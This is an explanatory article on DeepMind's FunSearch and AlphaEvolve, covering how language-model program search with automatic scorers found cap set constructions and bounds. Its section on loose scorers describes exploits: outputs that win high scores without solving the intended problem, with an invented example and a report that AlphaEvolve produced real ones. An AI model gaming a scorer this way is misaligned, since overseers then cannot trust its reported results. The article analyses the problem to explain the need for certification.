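# FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: mathematical results found by program search with an automatic scorer

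## What does it mean to let a scorer judge mathematical discoveries?

Google DeepMind built FunSearch and AlphaEvolve to search for mathematical objects and algorithms by writing computer programs. In both systems, a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code to continue whatever text it receives) writes a candidate program. A fixed piece of code, the scorer, runs the program and gives its output a number. The best-scoring programs go back to the language model as examples to improve on, and the cycle repeats thousands or millions of times. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, together with new results in combinatorics and new rules for packing items into bins. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced the successor, which applies the same idea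 more widely in mathematics and to practical problems in computing.

Nobody could read all of these programs as they appear. The scorer determines which ones are kept, and people usually look closely only at the few that score highest, so it matters a great deal what a score can prove.

### Hard to find, easy to check

Some solutions are much easier to check than to find. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates this with Facebook in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Finding 300 users who are all friends with one another is hard because there are far too many groups of 300 to try, and nobody knows a method that is significantly faster than trying them all. But given a list of 300 names, a computer with access to the friendship data can check all 44,850 pairs almost instantly.

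Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, in the sense that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, still open in December 2026. FunSearch does not depend on the answer. Romera-Paredes and colleagues restrict themselves to problems that are hard to solve but have an efficient scorer.

Mathematical proof has the same asymmetry. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if P equalled NP, one could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. (A formal proof spells out every step so that a computer can check it.) Yet a proof checker is a poor scorer for this kind of search, because it returns only yes or no. A search that improves by small steps needs a score that shows which of two failures is better. In the Facebook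 problem, where the goal is 300 mutual friends, finding 250 is clearly better than finding 200. It is much less clear what to count in an unfinished proof, which is why Romera-Paredes and colleagues put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope.

The check on the 300 names does not depend on whether a sociologist compiled the list or somebody guessed it. Only this makes a language model usable here, because language models are prone to confabulation, which means they produce plausible statements that are false. In his lecture slides, *FunSearch* (Fawzi, 2026), Omar Fawzi, one of FunSearch's designers, says that the team trusts the verification but not the language model's answers.

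### What a construction proves

Mathematicians call an explicit object of this kind a construction. A valid construction proves a bound, which is a limit on some best value that nobody yet knows. The list of 300 friends proves that the largest such group on Facebook has at least 300 members. Proving that no such group has 301 members requires an argument that covers every group of 301 people. Even a perfect scorer can't provide that argument, because it judges one candidate at a time.

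Whether a construction gives an upper or a lower bound on the unknown value depends on the problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from analysis where it gives an upper bound. The goal is to find a non-negative function on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4 that minimizes the peak of its convolution with itself, divided by the square of the area under the function. The minimum can be no larger than the ratio any particular function attains. The function 1/√(2x + 1/2) attains π/2, about 1.5708, which mathematicians once conjectured was the minimum, but another function had brought the ratio down to 1.50992 before AlphaEvolve was applied to the problem. The best lower bound at that point was 1.28, which had to come from a different kind of argument.

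A record can stand for years and look natural without being the optimum. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, most of which ask for bounds on some quantity, and report that in many cases it could work on only the upper or only the lower bound.

### The cap set problem

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of vectors of length n, with entries 0, 1 or 2, in which no three distinct vectors add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. Three entries add up to a multiple of 3 exactly when they are all equal or all different. The cap set problem is to find the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions.

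The card game SET uses the same rule. Each of its 81 cards has four features with three possible values each, so each card is a vector with n = 4. Players look for three cards that, in every feature, are either all alike or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no such three.

Checking is easy because, as Gijswijt (2019) explains, any two vectors x and y have exactly one partner, −x − y, that completes a forbidden triple. A scorer can compute the partner of each pair and check whether it is in the collection. For 512 vectors, that means checking 130,816 pairs, which is trivial for a computer. Searching is much harder because, for n = 8, Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that there are about 3 to the power 1,600 possibilities.

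The simplest way to build a cap set is with a greedy algorithm, which goes through the vectors in some order and keeps each one unless it forms a forbidden triple with two already kept. For n = 2 there are nine vectors, and in dictionary order the algorithm runs as follows.

| Vector | Decision | Forbidden triple |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | keep | |
| 01 | keep | |
| 02 | reject | 00, 01, 02 |
| 10 | keep | |
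| 11 | keep | |
| 12 | reject | 10, 11, 12 |
| 20 | reject | 00, 10, 20 |
| 21 | reject | 01, 11, 21 |
| 22 | reject | 00, 11, 22 |

The result is a cap set of four vectors, which proves that the maximum for n = 2 is at least four. Proving that the maximum is exactly four takes a separate argument. The nine vectors can be arranged in three rows according to their first entry. Each row is a forbidden triple, so a cap set has at most two vectors in any row, and a cap set of five would need two vectors in each of two rows and a single vector, P, in the third. The six vectors outside P's row form three pairs, each of which makes a forbidden triple with P. Four of those six are in the cap set, so it must contain both vectors of at least one pair, and therefore a forbidden triple. Hence a cap set of five is impossible. This proof does not construct a cap set, and running the greedy algorithm any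 number of times would not have produced the proof.

In higher dimensions, the algorithm using dictionary order always keeps exactly the vectors made of 0s and 1s. Three such vectors sum to zero modulo 3 only if they agree in every position, so no three distinct ones do, and the algorithm never rejects one. It rejects every vector that contains at least one 2. Replacing every 2 in such a vector with 0 gives a second vector, and replacing every 2 with 1 gives a third. Both new vectors consist of 0s and 1s and come earlier in dictionary order, so the algorithm has already kept them, and together with the original they sum to zero modulo 3. The algorithm therefore keeps 2 to the power n vectors, which is 256 for n = 8.

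This is a poor result, as a comparison with the best known cap sets makes plain.

| n | All vectors | Greedy, dictionary order | Largest known cap set | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 81 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 243 | 32 | 45 | 45 |
| 6 | 729 | 64 | 112 | 112 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 128 | 236 | 288 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 256 | 512 | 771 |

The figure of 512 comes from FunSearch. Up to n = 6, the two right-hand columns agree and the problem is solved. For n = 7, Thackeray (2022), in *The cap set problem*, proved that no cap set of 289 vectors exists, using a long case analysis that relies on computer searches. The upper bound of 771 for n = 8 also comes from a computer search, according to *New Method for Constructing Complete Cap Sets* (Karapetyan and Karapetyan, 2026). The true maximum in eight dimensions could be anywhere from 512 to 771.

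A gap also remains as n grows without limit. The size of the largest cap set grows roughly like a constant to the power n. The vectors of 0s and 1s form a cap set of size 2^n, so this constant is at least 2. Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, proves by construction that it exceeds 2.2292. The best upper bound, about 2.7551, comes from an algebraic technique called the polynomial method.

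A program search can improve the order in which the greedy algorithm considers the vectors. For n = 2 the order makes no difference, since every order ends with four vectors. From n = 3 onwards it matters. For n = 3, dictionary order yields 8 vectors where 9 are possible. Some order always reaches the optimum, because if the members of a largest cap set come first, the greedy algorithm keeps all of them and rejects everything else. Nobody knows such an order in advance for n = 8, so the whole difficulty of the problem is finding one.

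FunSearch exploits this by having people write the greedy algorithm, called the skeleton, and keeping it fixed. The language model rewrites only a priority function, which gives each vector a number, and the skeleton always adds the highest-ranked vector still allowed. The search starts from a function that gives every vector the same number. If the program breaks ties in dictionary order, this function produces a cap set of 256 vectors in eight dimensions. Fawzi points out a second benefit, that the output is guaranteed to be a cap set because the skeleton never adds a vector that would complete a forbidden triple. A bad priority function can therefore make the set smaller but not invalid.

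### Evolution with a language model

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies of the better ones, scores the copies and discards the weak. Genetic programming, an older method, applies this to computer programs, but its users have to design the permitted alterations by hand, often again for each new problem. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model makes the alterations. Because the model learned from code that people wrote, it tends to propose changes a programmer might try, whereas older methods mostly made random ones.

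FunSearch's language model need not understand the mathematics to be useful. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that it makes little use of the problem's context, and regard it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea. If they are right, the fact that the model proposed a result is no reason to believe it. Any such reason has to come from the scorer or from something people do afterwards.

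### The score and the intended problem

A scorer is a piece of code, and people write it. The intended problem is the mathematical question they want answered, and the code may or may not capture it. Here is an invented scorer for the cap set problem, in two lines:

    if three distinct vectors in the list sum to zero modulo 3, return 0
    otherwise, return the length of the list

This scorer has a flaw that is easy to miss. A program that outputs the vector 00 a thousand times gets a score of 1,000, although the true maximum for n = 2 is four. The list contains no three distinct vectors, so it passes the first line, and the second line counts every repetition.

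A scorer like this one, which gives high scores to some outputs that do not solve the intended problem, is a loose scorer. An output that scores well only because the scorer is loose is an exploit, whether or not anyone intended it. Selection favours high scores, so if a thousand copies of 00 score higher than any valid cap set, copies of 00 will take over the population. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve produce real exploits.

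This is easy to fix by counting only distinct vectors. FunSearch's skeleton would have prevented the problem anyway, because it can add each vector only once. A scorer can check all 130,816 pairs in a cap set of 512 vectors, but other problems may require a condition on a function to hold at infinitely many points. A scorer that tests a finite sample of those points can miss violations between them. A high score on such a problem needs certification, a separate exact check or proof that the construction meets every condition of the intended problem.

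The score alone can't distinguish an exploit from a discovery, since both beat the old record. People who understand why a construction works can tell them apart, but much of what program search produces comes without that understanding. A list of 512 vectors, for example, doesn't show why the construction works. This hardly matters for the claim that a cap set of that size exists, because the pairs of vectors have been checked and anyone can check them again. It matters more when the scorer tests only a sample, or when someone wants to rely on a program for sizes at which nobody has run it. When is it reasonable to accept a high-scoring solution that nobody understands?

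## How do FunSearch and AlphaEvolve turn scores into better programs?

The top-scoring program at the end of a run usually descends from a long line of earlier programs. At almost every step, the score determined which programs the system used to generate new ones. FunSearch is the simpler of the two systems, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues published its pseudocode and settings, so readers can follow its cycle in detail.

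### One FunSearch cycle

A run begins with a specification, a short human-written Python file that contains the scorer, a first version of the function to evolve and usually a skeleton. FunSearch can run without a skeleton, but then the language model has to keep recreating code that people already know how to write, and it may make a mistake each time.

The cap set skeleton is the greedy algorithm described earlier. It breaks ties in dictionary order and calls the priority function once for each vector before choosing any, so the function can't take into account which vectors are already in the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues were surprised that such simple functions give good cap sets, and got no better results from functions that made fuller use of the current state.

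In three dimensions, the search starts from the dictionary-order cap set of eight vectors. Here is an invented priority function that does better:

    def priority(el, n):
        return 1.0 if (el[0]**2 + el[1]**2 - el[2]) % 3 == 0 else 0.0

It gives priority 1 to the nine vectors whose third entry equals the sum of the squares of the other two, modulo 3, and priority 0 to the remaining 18. No three of the nine form a forbidden triple, so the skeleton adds all nine first and then rejects the other 18. The score rises from 8 to 9, the maximum for n = 3.

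FunSearch asks the language model for new priority functions by giving it a prompt of unfinished code. It draws two earlier programs from its database and copies their priority functions into the prompt, the lower-scoring one first, as priority_v0 and priority_v1. Below them it adds the header of a function called priority_v2, and the model continues the text by writing the body. When version 1 is better than version 0, a natural continuation is an even better version 2. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this best-shot prompting. They include two functions so that the model can pick up patterns across them and combine their ideas. At the start of a run, the database may hold only one program, and the prompt then contains just that one.

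The prompt gives the two functions in order of score but leaves out the scores themselves. FunSearch also removes every other function that comes before the priority function in the specification. In the cap set file, this removes the scorer and the whole greedy algorithm, so only comments in the code can show the model how the skeleton will use the numbers the priority function returns.

The model writes four different continuations of each prompt. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a Google model for writing code, without training it further on their problems.

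FunSearch then puts each new function into the skeleton and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access and with limits on time and memory. The limits were 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes for cap sets, and 300 seconds and 5 gigabytes for bin packing. The program runs once for each input, such as each of several values of n. Every run that finishes in time and gives a valid output adds a score to the program's record. FunSearch also rejects any function that calls one of the earlier versions in its prompt, so every stored program can run on its own.

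A program with no scores never enters the database, but in the published pseudocode one successful run is enough. The invented function above would crash for n = 2, where vectors have no third entry, but it would still enter because of its score for n = 3. FunSearch combines a program's scores into a single number, such as their average. However, averaging only the successful runs would favour programs that crash in low dimensions, where even the best cap sets are small.

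### Which programs go back to the model

FunSearch divides its programs into ten separate populations, called islands, to keep them varied. If every prompt contained the two best programs overall, the database would soon fill up with near-copies of them, and the search would stall once no small change to those programs improved the score. Each island starts with a copy of the first program. For every prompt, FunSearch picks an island at random, takes both programs from it and later stores the new programs there.

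Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best program and deletes all programs on the five lowest-ranked islands. It restarts each emptied island with only the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Programs move between islands in no other way, so the searches are independent between resets. Each reset shifts computing time from unpromising searches to new ones with better starting points.

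Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have the same score on every input. For example, cap set programs that score 9, 20 and 42 in three, four and five dimensions form one group, and those that score 9, 18 and 45 form another. FunSearch first chooses a group and then a program from that group. A language model can easily produce a thousand trivial variants of one program, which would crowd out the others if FunSearch drew from all programs directly. Grouping prevents this because the variants share a single group's chance of being chosen.

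The formula in Romera-Paredes and colleagues' Methods section gives group i the probability

    P_i = exp(s_i / T) / (sum of exp(s_j / T) over all groups j)

Here s_i is the group's combined score, and T is a number called the temperature. A high temperature evens out the chances, while a low one concentrates them on the best groups. The temperature depends on how many programs the island has stored, a number written here as m:

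    T = T_0 × (1 − (m mod N) / N)

The expression m mod N is the remainder when m is divided by N. With the published settings, T_0 = 0.1 and N = 30,000, the temperature falls from 0.1 almost to zero while the island gains 30,000 programs. It then jumps back to 0.1 and falls again, so FunSearch alternates between choosing broadly among programs and working almost entirely on the best ones. Resetting an island also returns its temperature to 0.1.

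Bin packing, the task of fitting items of various sizes into as few equal bins as possible, is one example. One of the training sets contained 20 lists of 120 items each. Suppose a program's score is minus the average number of bins it needs per list, and an island has three groups, with averages of 50.2, 50.1 and 50.0 bins. Each reduction of 0.1 saves two bins across the 20 lists. The groups' chances are then as follows.

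| Programs stored | Temperature | 50.2 bins | 50.1 bins | 50.0 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.10 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 45,000 | 0.05 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| 57,000 | 0.01 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

The size of the scores matters as much as the temperature. If the score is the size of a cap set in a single dimension, a group whose score is one vector higher than another's is exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely to be drawn, even at the highest temperature. Nearly every draw then comes from the island's best group, so variety has to come from the other islands and from differences between programs with equal scores.

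Once FunSearch has chosen a group, it favours the shorter programs in it. This is the only part of the selection that depends on a program's text and not on its scores, which are the same for every program in the group. Romera-Paredes and colleagues expect good solutions to mathematical problems to have structure, and structured objects often have short descriptions. One of their programs generates a set of more than 200,000 vectors in only a few lines. Short programs are also easier for people to read. The printed formula for favouring short programs has a mistake, because it counts lengths as negative numbers and then divides by one of them, which taken literally would favour longer programs.

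### The scale of a run

FunSearch's published results took on the order of a million samples, each a new function written by the language model. The system typically used 15 samplers, which run the model on specialized chips, and 150 evaluators, which run the scorer on ordinary processors. Samplers and evaluators work at the same time, so slow scoring doesn't hold up the model.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated that repeating one of the larger searches, which needed about two million programs, would take two days and cost between $800 and $1,400. They assumed 160 evaluators and 15 copies of StarCoder, an openly available model. That works out at about 12 programs per second, with about 14 seconds of processor time for each. The search would restart half of the islands about a dozen times.

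### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve uses the same cycle but removes most of its limits. The table is based on Google DeepMind's comparison of the two systems and adds the models and some prompt details.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one function | an entire file |
| Length of that code | 10 to 20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
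| Language models | Codey | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro |
| Prompt | earlier functions | earlier programs, scores, outputs, instructions, literature |
| Time to score one program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on specialized chips |
| Quantities to maximize | one | one or several |
| Samples in a run | millions | thousands |

The user marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change, and everything outside them serves as the skeleton. The language model usually returns a list of edits, each consisting of an exact passage from the current code and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and sends the resulting program to the scorer. The model can therefore change two lines in a file of several hundred and leave the rest as it was. For very short code, the user can ask for a complete rewrite instead.

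Large changes build up from many such steps. AlphaEvolve's search for faster ways to multiply matrices began with a standard numerical optimization program. After 15 rounds of edits, the program had a different optimizer, different starting values, added random noise and new terms in the quantity it minimized.

AlphaEvolve's prompts contain far more than FunSearch's. Each one shows the program to improve and several others from the database, with their scores and often their output. The user can add equations, explanations or whole research papers. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which describes how people work with AlphaEvolve, lists a problem statement in ordinary language among the things a user supplies. AlphaEvolve can also pick at random among alternative wordings that people have written, which makes the replies more varied. The language model can also propose instructions for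 future prompts, and these instructions evolve in their own database alongside the programs.

AlphaEvolve uses two models to write programs. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and produces most of the suggestions, while the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes better ones. Because a run needs thousands of samples rather than millions, each program can take much longer to score. Google DeepMind considers about 100 hours of computing per program feasible. At that rate, scoring a thousand programs takes 100,000 hours, while scoring a million, as in FunSearch, would take 100 million.

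AlphaEvolve can score programs in stages to avoid wasting time on bad ones. A new program first runs on small, easy tests and moves on to harder ones only if it does well. AlphaEvolve can also split the scoring of a single program across many machines. This doesn't reduce the total computing, but it produces the score sooner, so AlphaEvolve can run more generations of programs in the same number of days.

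AlphaEvolve can also ask a language model to grade programs on desirable properties that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity. It can then add the grade to a program's scores or discard programs that fail. The grade is subjective, so it can guide the search but can't help prove a result.

A program can have several scores. In the matrix work, AlphaEvolve ran each candidate program many times from different random starting points. It recorded the smallest number of multiplications the program achieved and the fraction of starting points that led to that number. The number of multiplications is a whole number and rarely improves, but the fraction can rise gradually, so it can separate two programs whose best results are equal. Google DeepMind reports that extra scores often help even when the user cares about only one, and suggests this is because programs that are good in different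 ways give the model more varied examples.

AlphaEvolve's database combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an older algorithm that sorts candidates into cells by their features and keeps the best one in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. A short program can then stay in the database even if a long one has a better score, because the two are in different cells.

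### Search mode

For most of its mathematical results, AlphaEvolve evolved a different kind of program than FunSearch did. Georgiev and colleagues explain the difference with a problem about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. The task is to find a graph on 50 points with as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. A standard local search starts with a random graph, adds or removes an edge, and keeps the change if it improves the score. Each trial takes almost no computation. A call to a language model takes vastly more, so a system that needs one call for every graph can test only a tiny fraction as many.

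Searching through programs may still succeed if the best graph has a short description. Here the best graph is the Hoffman–Singleton graph, which is highly symmetric, and many different short programs generate it. Most of the graphs where local search gets stuck are irregular, and perhaps no short program produces them, so a search through programs tends to avoid them. This advantage shrinks when the best construction has no such pattern, and a method that runs many more trials is then hard to beat.

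In search mode, AlphaEvolve also tests large numbers of constructions. Each candidate program searches for constructions. The scorer runs it for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and gives it the score of the best construction it finds. A program that tries 10,000 constructions per second will test a million in that time, from a single call to the language model.

Each program receives the best construction that any earlier program has found and has to improve it within a time limit, which was 1,000 seconds in an example from Google DeepMind. Returning that construction unchanged would only equal the record, so only an improvement counts. As a result, broad searches that make large changes do well early on, when the best construction is still poor, while the gains near the end come from programs that make small adjustments suited to the particular problem.

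A record in search mode thus often comes from a chain of programs. The last program might do badly from a random start, and reading it may reveal little about why the construction is good. Georgiev and colleagues accept these limitations because mathematicians can check and study the construction without those programs.

The time limit also makes a run's processor time predictable, since the total grows in proportion to the number of model calls. Five thousand programs at 1,000 seconds each take about 1,400 hours on a single processor.

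Google DeepMind suspects that programs that build a construction directly work better for problems with highly symmetric solutions, because those programs can be short. It suspects that evolved search methods work better for other problems.

### Generalizer mode

In search mode, AlphaEvolve works on one problem size at a time, so finding a good way to pack 11 shapes into a square doesn't give it a way to pack 12. In generalizer mode, it has to write a single program that gives a construction for any size n, and the scorer runs that program on a range of values of n. Georgiev and colleagues hope that the model will find a pattern in the good solutions for small n, many of which are already optimal, that also works for larger n.

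As a simple example, such a program might list every vector of length n that contains only 0s and 1s. The rule is easy to see in the code, and it gives a valid cap set in every dimension. Running the scorer on the program for n from 2 to 8 would confirm that each of those sets is valid, but it would not show that the set for n = 9 is valid. The short proof given earlier covers every n.

FunSearch's priority functions take n as an input, so one function can run in several dimensions, but the skeleton still has to build each cap set vector by vector. A generalizer program can amount to an explicit formula. Georgiev and colleagues found generalizer mode harder than search mode, but it produced some of the results that excited them most, including one that inspired a new paper by Terence Tao.

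### The systems in late 2026

In May 2026, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as a core component of its infrastructure and a regular tool in the design of its AI chips. The company reports that AlphaEvolve cut by 20 per cent the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage, and that it found better rules for managing cached data in two days, where earlier work had taken months. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, presented a version for outside customers, at first as a private preview. It became generally available in July 2026, as Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. Some of the company's newer work combines the search for algorithms with formal proof. In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, Shirobokov, who also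 helped develop AlphaEvolve, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) use teams of AI agents and formal verification to improve quantum algorithms.

Researchers outside the company can use open versions. The public FunSearch code includes the evolutionary algorithm but runs only one process at a time. For AlphaEvolve, Georgiev and colleagues name OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve as open-source systems that followed its release, and *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) also cites EvoX, from March 2026. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), uses islands and can run on models whose weights anyone can download. Its developers report that it equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. In their own runs with equal budgets, it did better than both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is less controlled because it uses published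 results rather than new runs under the same conditions.

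## What did FunSearch discover about cap sets?

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions. The largest previously known had 496. FunSearch also helped raise the lower bound on how fast the largest cap set grows with dimension. The two results came from separate searches, and the second depended much more on people reading the evolved programs.

The simplest way to build a large cap set is to attach every vector of one cap set to every vector of another. The result, called their direct product, is always a cap set. Combining the 236-vector set in seven dimensions with the vectors 0 and 1 this way gives only 472 vectors in eight dimensions, and the old record of 496 took a more complicated combination of smaller sets. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors without being given a way to combine smaller ones, though Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that only four of 140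 runs reached that size.

### From the program to an explicit construction

The winning priority function depends heavily on three comparisons: whether a vector's second entry equals its eighth, its third equals its seventh, and its fourth equals its sixth. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call each match a reflection.

The function alone doesn't describe the cap set, because the skeleton rejects highly ranked vectors that would complete a forbidden triple. So the researchers also looked at the 512 vectors in the order in which the skeleton had added them. The first 128 contained no zeros, the next 256 had exactly four non-zero entries, and the last 128 had exactly five. The first block contains half of the 256 vectors without zeros. Following a hint in the code, the researchers counted reflections and found that this half consists of the vectors with at least two reflections. With further analysis,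 they found rules for the other blocks too.

| Vectors | Non-zero entries | Reflections | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8 | 2 or 3 | none |
| 256 | 4 | 0 or 1 | the non-zero positions are one of 24 listed sets |
| 128 | 5 | 0 or 1 | the zero positions are one of 8 listed sets; the second and eighth entries never share a non-zero value, nor do the third and seventh |

These rules partly explain why the construction works. Suppose two different vectors x and y from the first block have two reflections in common. The only vector that would complete a forbidden triple with them, −x − y, also has those two reflections. Vectors in the second and third blocks have fewer reflections, so −x − y is in neither. It isn't in the first block either, because it has a zero wherever x and y differ. Ruling out forbidden triples among other combinations of vectors also requires the listed positions.

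The construction resembles the Hill cap, the optimal set of 112 vectors in six dimensions. The Hill cap also contains half of the vectors without zeros, and 80 vectors with zeros in half their positions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest studying whether such constructions extend to higher dimensions.

### Checking the 512 vectors

Anyone can check the set by confirming that its 512 vectors are all different and that, for each of the 130,816 pairs, the third vector on the line through the pair is not in the set.

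For example, the list contains 11111111 and 11110000. Their partner has a 1 where both have a 1, and a 2 where one has a 1 and the other has a 0, so it is 11112222. This vector isn't in the first block because it has no zeros and no reflections, and it isn't in the other two because they contain only vectors with zeros.

This check doesn't use the skeleton, the priority function or the language model, so a bug in any of them couldn't make an invalid set pass. The score was the number of vectors in the set, which is the same quantity as in the mathematical claim.

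### From one cap set to a growth rate

Mathematicians care more about how the maximum size grows with the dimension n. The growth constant mentioned earlier, called the cap set capacity C, is the value that the nth root of the maximum size approaches as n grows.

Any cap set gives a lower bound on C through repeated direct products. The product of k copies of the 112-vector set has 112^k vectors in 6k dimensions, so C is at least 112^(1/6), or about 2.1955. The new 512-vector set gives a lower bound of only 512^(1/8), about 2.1810. It would have needed 540 vectors to beat the bound from the 112-vector set, so the record in eight dimensions did not improve the lower bound on C.

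Joining many direct products into one set gives better bounds. *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (Tyrrell, 2022) describes the method, which goes back to earlier work by Yves Edel and others. It starts with three cap sets in six dimensions: A0 with 12 vectors, and A1 and A2 with 112 each. No forbidden triple has two vectors from A0 and one from A1 or A2, or one vector from each of the three sets.

A string of 0s, 1s and 2s then serves as a recipe for a direct product. The string 102, for example, stands for A1 × A0 × A2, a cap set in 18 dimensions. A collection of recipes of equal length is called an admissible set if it meets two conditions:

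- For any two recipes, each has a 0 at some position where the other doesn't.
- For any three recipes, there is a position where their entries are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, in some order.

The union of the direct products of all recipes in an admissible set is always a cap set. Three vectors from the same recipe can't form a forbidden triple, because each direct product is a cap set. If two vectors come from one recipe and the third from another, the first condition gives a position where the two have parts from A0 and the third has a part from A1 or A2, and these parts can't sum to zero. If all three come from different recipes, the second condition gives a position where the same argument works.

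The three recipes 022, 102 and 110 form an admissible set, and for any n, the same pattern gives n recipes of length n, each with a single 0. Together they produce n × 12 × 112^(n−1) vectors. The direct product of n copies of the 112-vector set has 112^n vectors, so the recipes produce a larger set when 12n exceeds 112, that is, when n is at least 10.

The admissible sets in FunSearch's searches allow more zeros. An (n, w) set consists of recipes of length n, each with exactly w non-zero entries, and no two recipes have their non-zero entries in the same positions. The set can therefore have at most as many recipes as there are ways to choose w positions out of n. A set that reaches this limit is full-size, and a smaller one is partial.

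### One bound worked out

FunSearch's best bound comes from a partial (24, 17) set of 237,984 recipes. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) points out that Romera-Paredes and colleagues didn't state the calculation behind this bound. *X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula.

The method first enlarges the building blocks. Joining m recipes of length m, each with a single 0, produces a block of b0 = m × 12 × 112^(m−1) vectors to replace A0. Blocks of b1 = 112^m vectors replace A1 and A2. An (n, w) admissible set of s recipes then gives

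    C ≥ (s × b0^(n−w) × b1^w)^(1/(6mn))

For the (24, 17) set, m = 4 gives the best result, with b0 = 67,436,544 and b1 = 157,351,936. The cap set has 6 × 4 × 24 = 576 dimensions. The ratio of b0 to b1 is exactly 3/7, so each of the seven zeros in a recipe multiplies the recipe's contribution by 3/7. The cap set therefore has 237,984 × (3/7)^7, or about 632, times as many vectors as the direct product of 96 copies of the 112-vector set. The 576th root of 632 is about 1.01126, and multiplying 2.1955 by this number gives 2.2202.

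### A symmetry in the code

FunSearch looked for admissible sets as it had for cap sets, but with a priority function that ranked recipes. It first found a full-size (12, 7) set, which raised the bound from Tyrrell's 2.2180 to 2.2184.

When the researchers read this program, they saw that it used only the remainder of each position's number after division by 4, and that it compared each entry only with those four or eight places away. The twelve positions therefore fell into four groups of three, and rotating the entries within a group did not change the priority.

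The team also used FunSearch to make the program clearer. They subtracted a tiny penalty from the score for each highly ranked recipe that wasn't in the final set, so that the function would describe the set more closely. The new function was longer than the first, but its regularities were easier to see.

A symmetric priority function doesn't guarantee a symmetric set, because the skeleton might accept one recipe and reject a rotated version of it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore checked the set itself and found that it was symmetric.

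The researchers then rewrote the skeleton to build only symmetric sets. Three entries of 0, 1 or 2 can form 27 patterns, or 11 if rotations count as the same. Seven of these can be used in a symmetric admissible set, so a string of eight symbols, each with seven possible values, can stand for a recipe of length 24 and all its rotations. Before the number of zeros is fixed, there are about 5.8 million such strings, compared with 282 billion strings of 24 entries. The smaller search space made it possible to find much larger sets.

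| Admissible set | Recipes found | Largest possible number | Lower bound on C | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 7) | 330 | 330 | 2.2180 | Tyrrell |
| (12, 7) | 792 | 792 | 2.2184 | Romera-Paredes and colleagues |
| (15, 10) | 3,003 | 3,003 | 2.219486 | Romera-Paredes and colleagues |
| (21, 15) | 43,596 | 54,264 | 2.2200 | Romera-Paredes and colleagues |
| (24, 17) | 237,984 | 346,104 | 2.2202 | Romera-Paredes and colleagues |

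These bounds depend on more human mathematics than the 512-vector set does. The program tests the shorter strings rather than the more than two quadrillion triples that the 237,984 recipes form. A theorem by Romera-Paredes and colleagues guarantees that a valid collection of strings expands into an admissible set. The proof relies on a table that permits 49 of 84 combinations of symbols. The score is therefore only as reliable as this theorem and the code that applies it. Turning the admissible set into a bound on C also requires the older theorem about joining direct products.

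FunSearch raised the lower bound by 0.0022, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the largest improvement in 20 years. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the main other improvement in that period was Tyrrell's, of about 0.0006. Edel's 2004 paper had raised the bound by 0.0072. The best upper bound is about 2.756, so FunSearch closed roughly 0.4 per cent of the gap between the two bounds.

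### Later searches

X-evolve goes beyond FunSearch by having the language model write programs with several options at marked places. Each program represents every combination of its options, about 10^15 for the record-setting program. An ordinary search algorithm then uses the scores to look for good combinations without calling the language model again. Zhai and colleagues found a partial (27, 19) set of 1,270,863 recipes, which gives a bound of 2.2203. They usually needed fewer than 20,000 calls to a language model. Their gains shrank as the recipes got longer, with the bound rising by 0.0002 from length 21 to 24 and by 0.0001 from 24 to 27.

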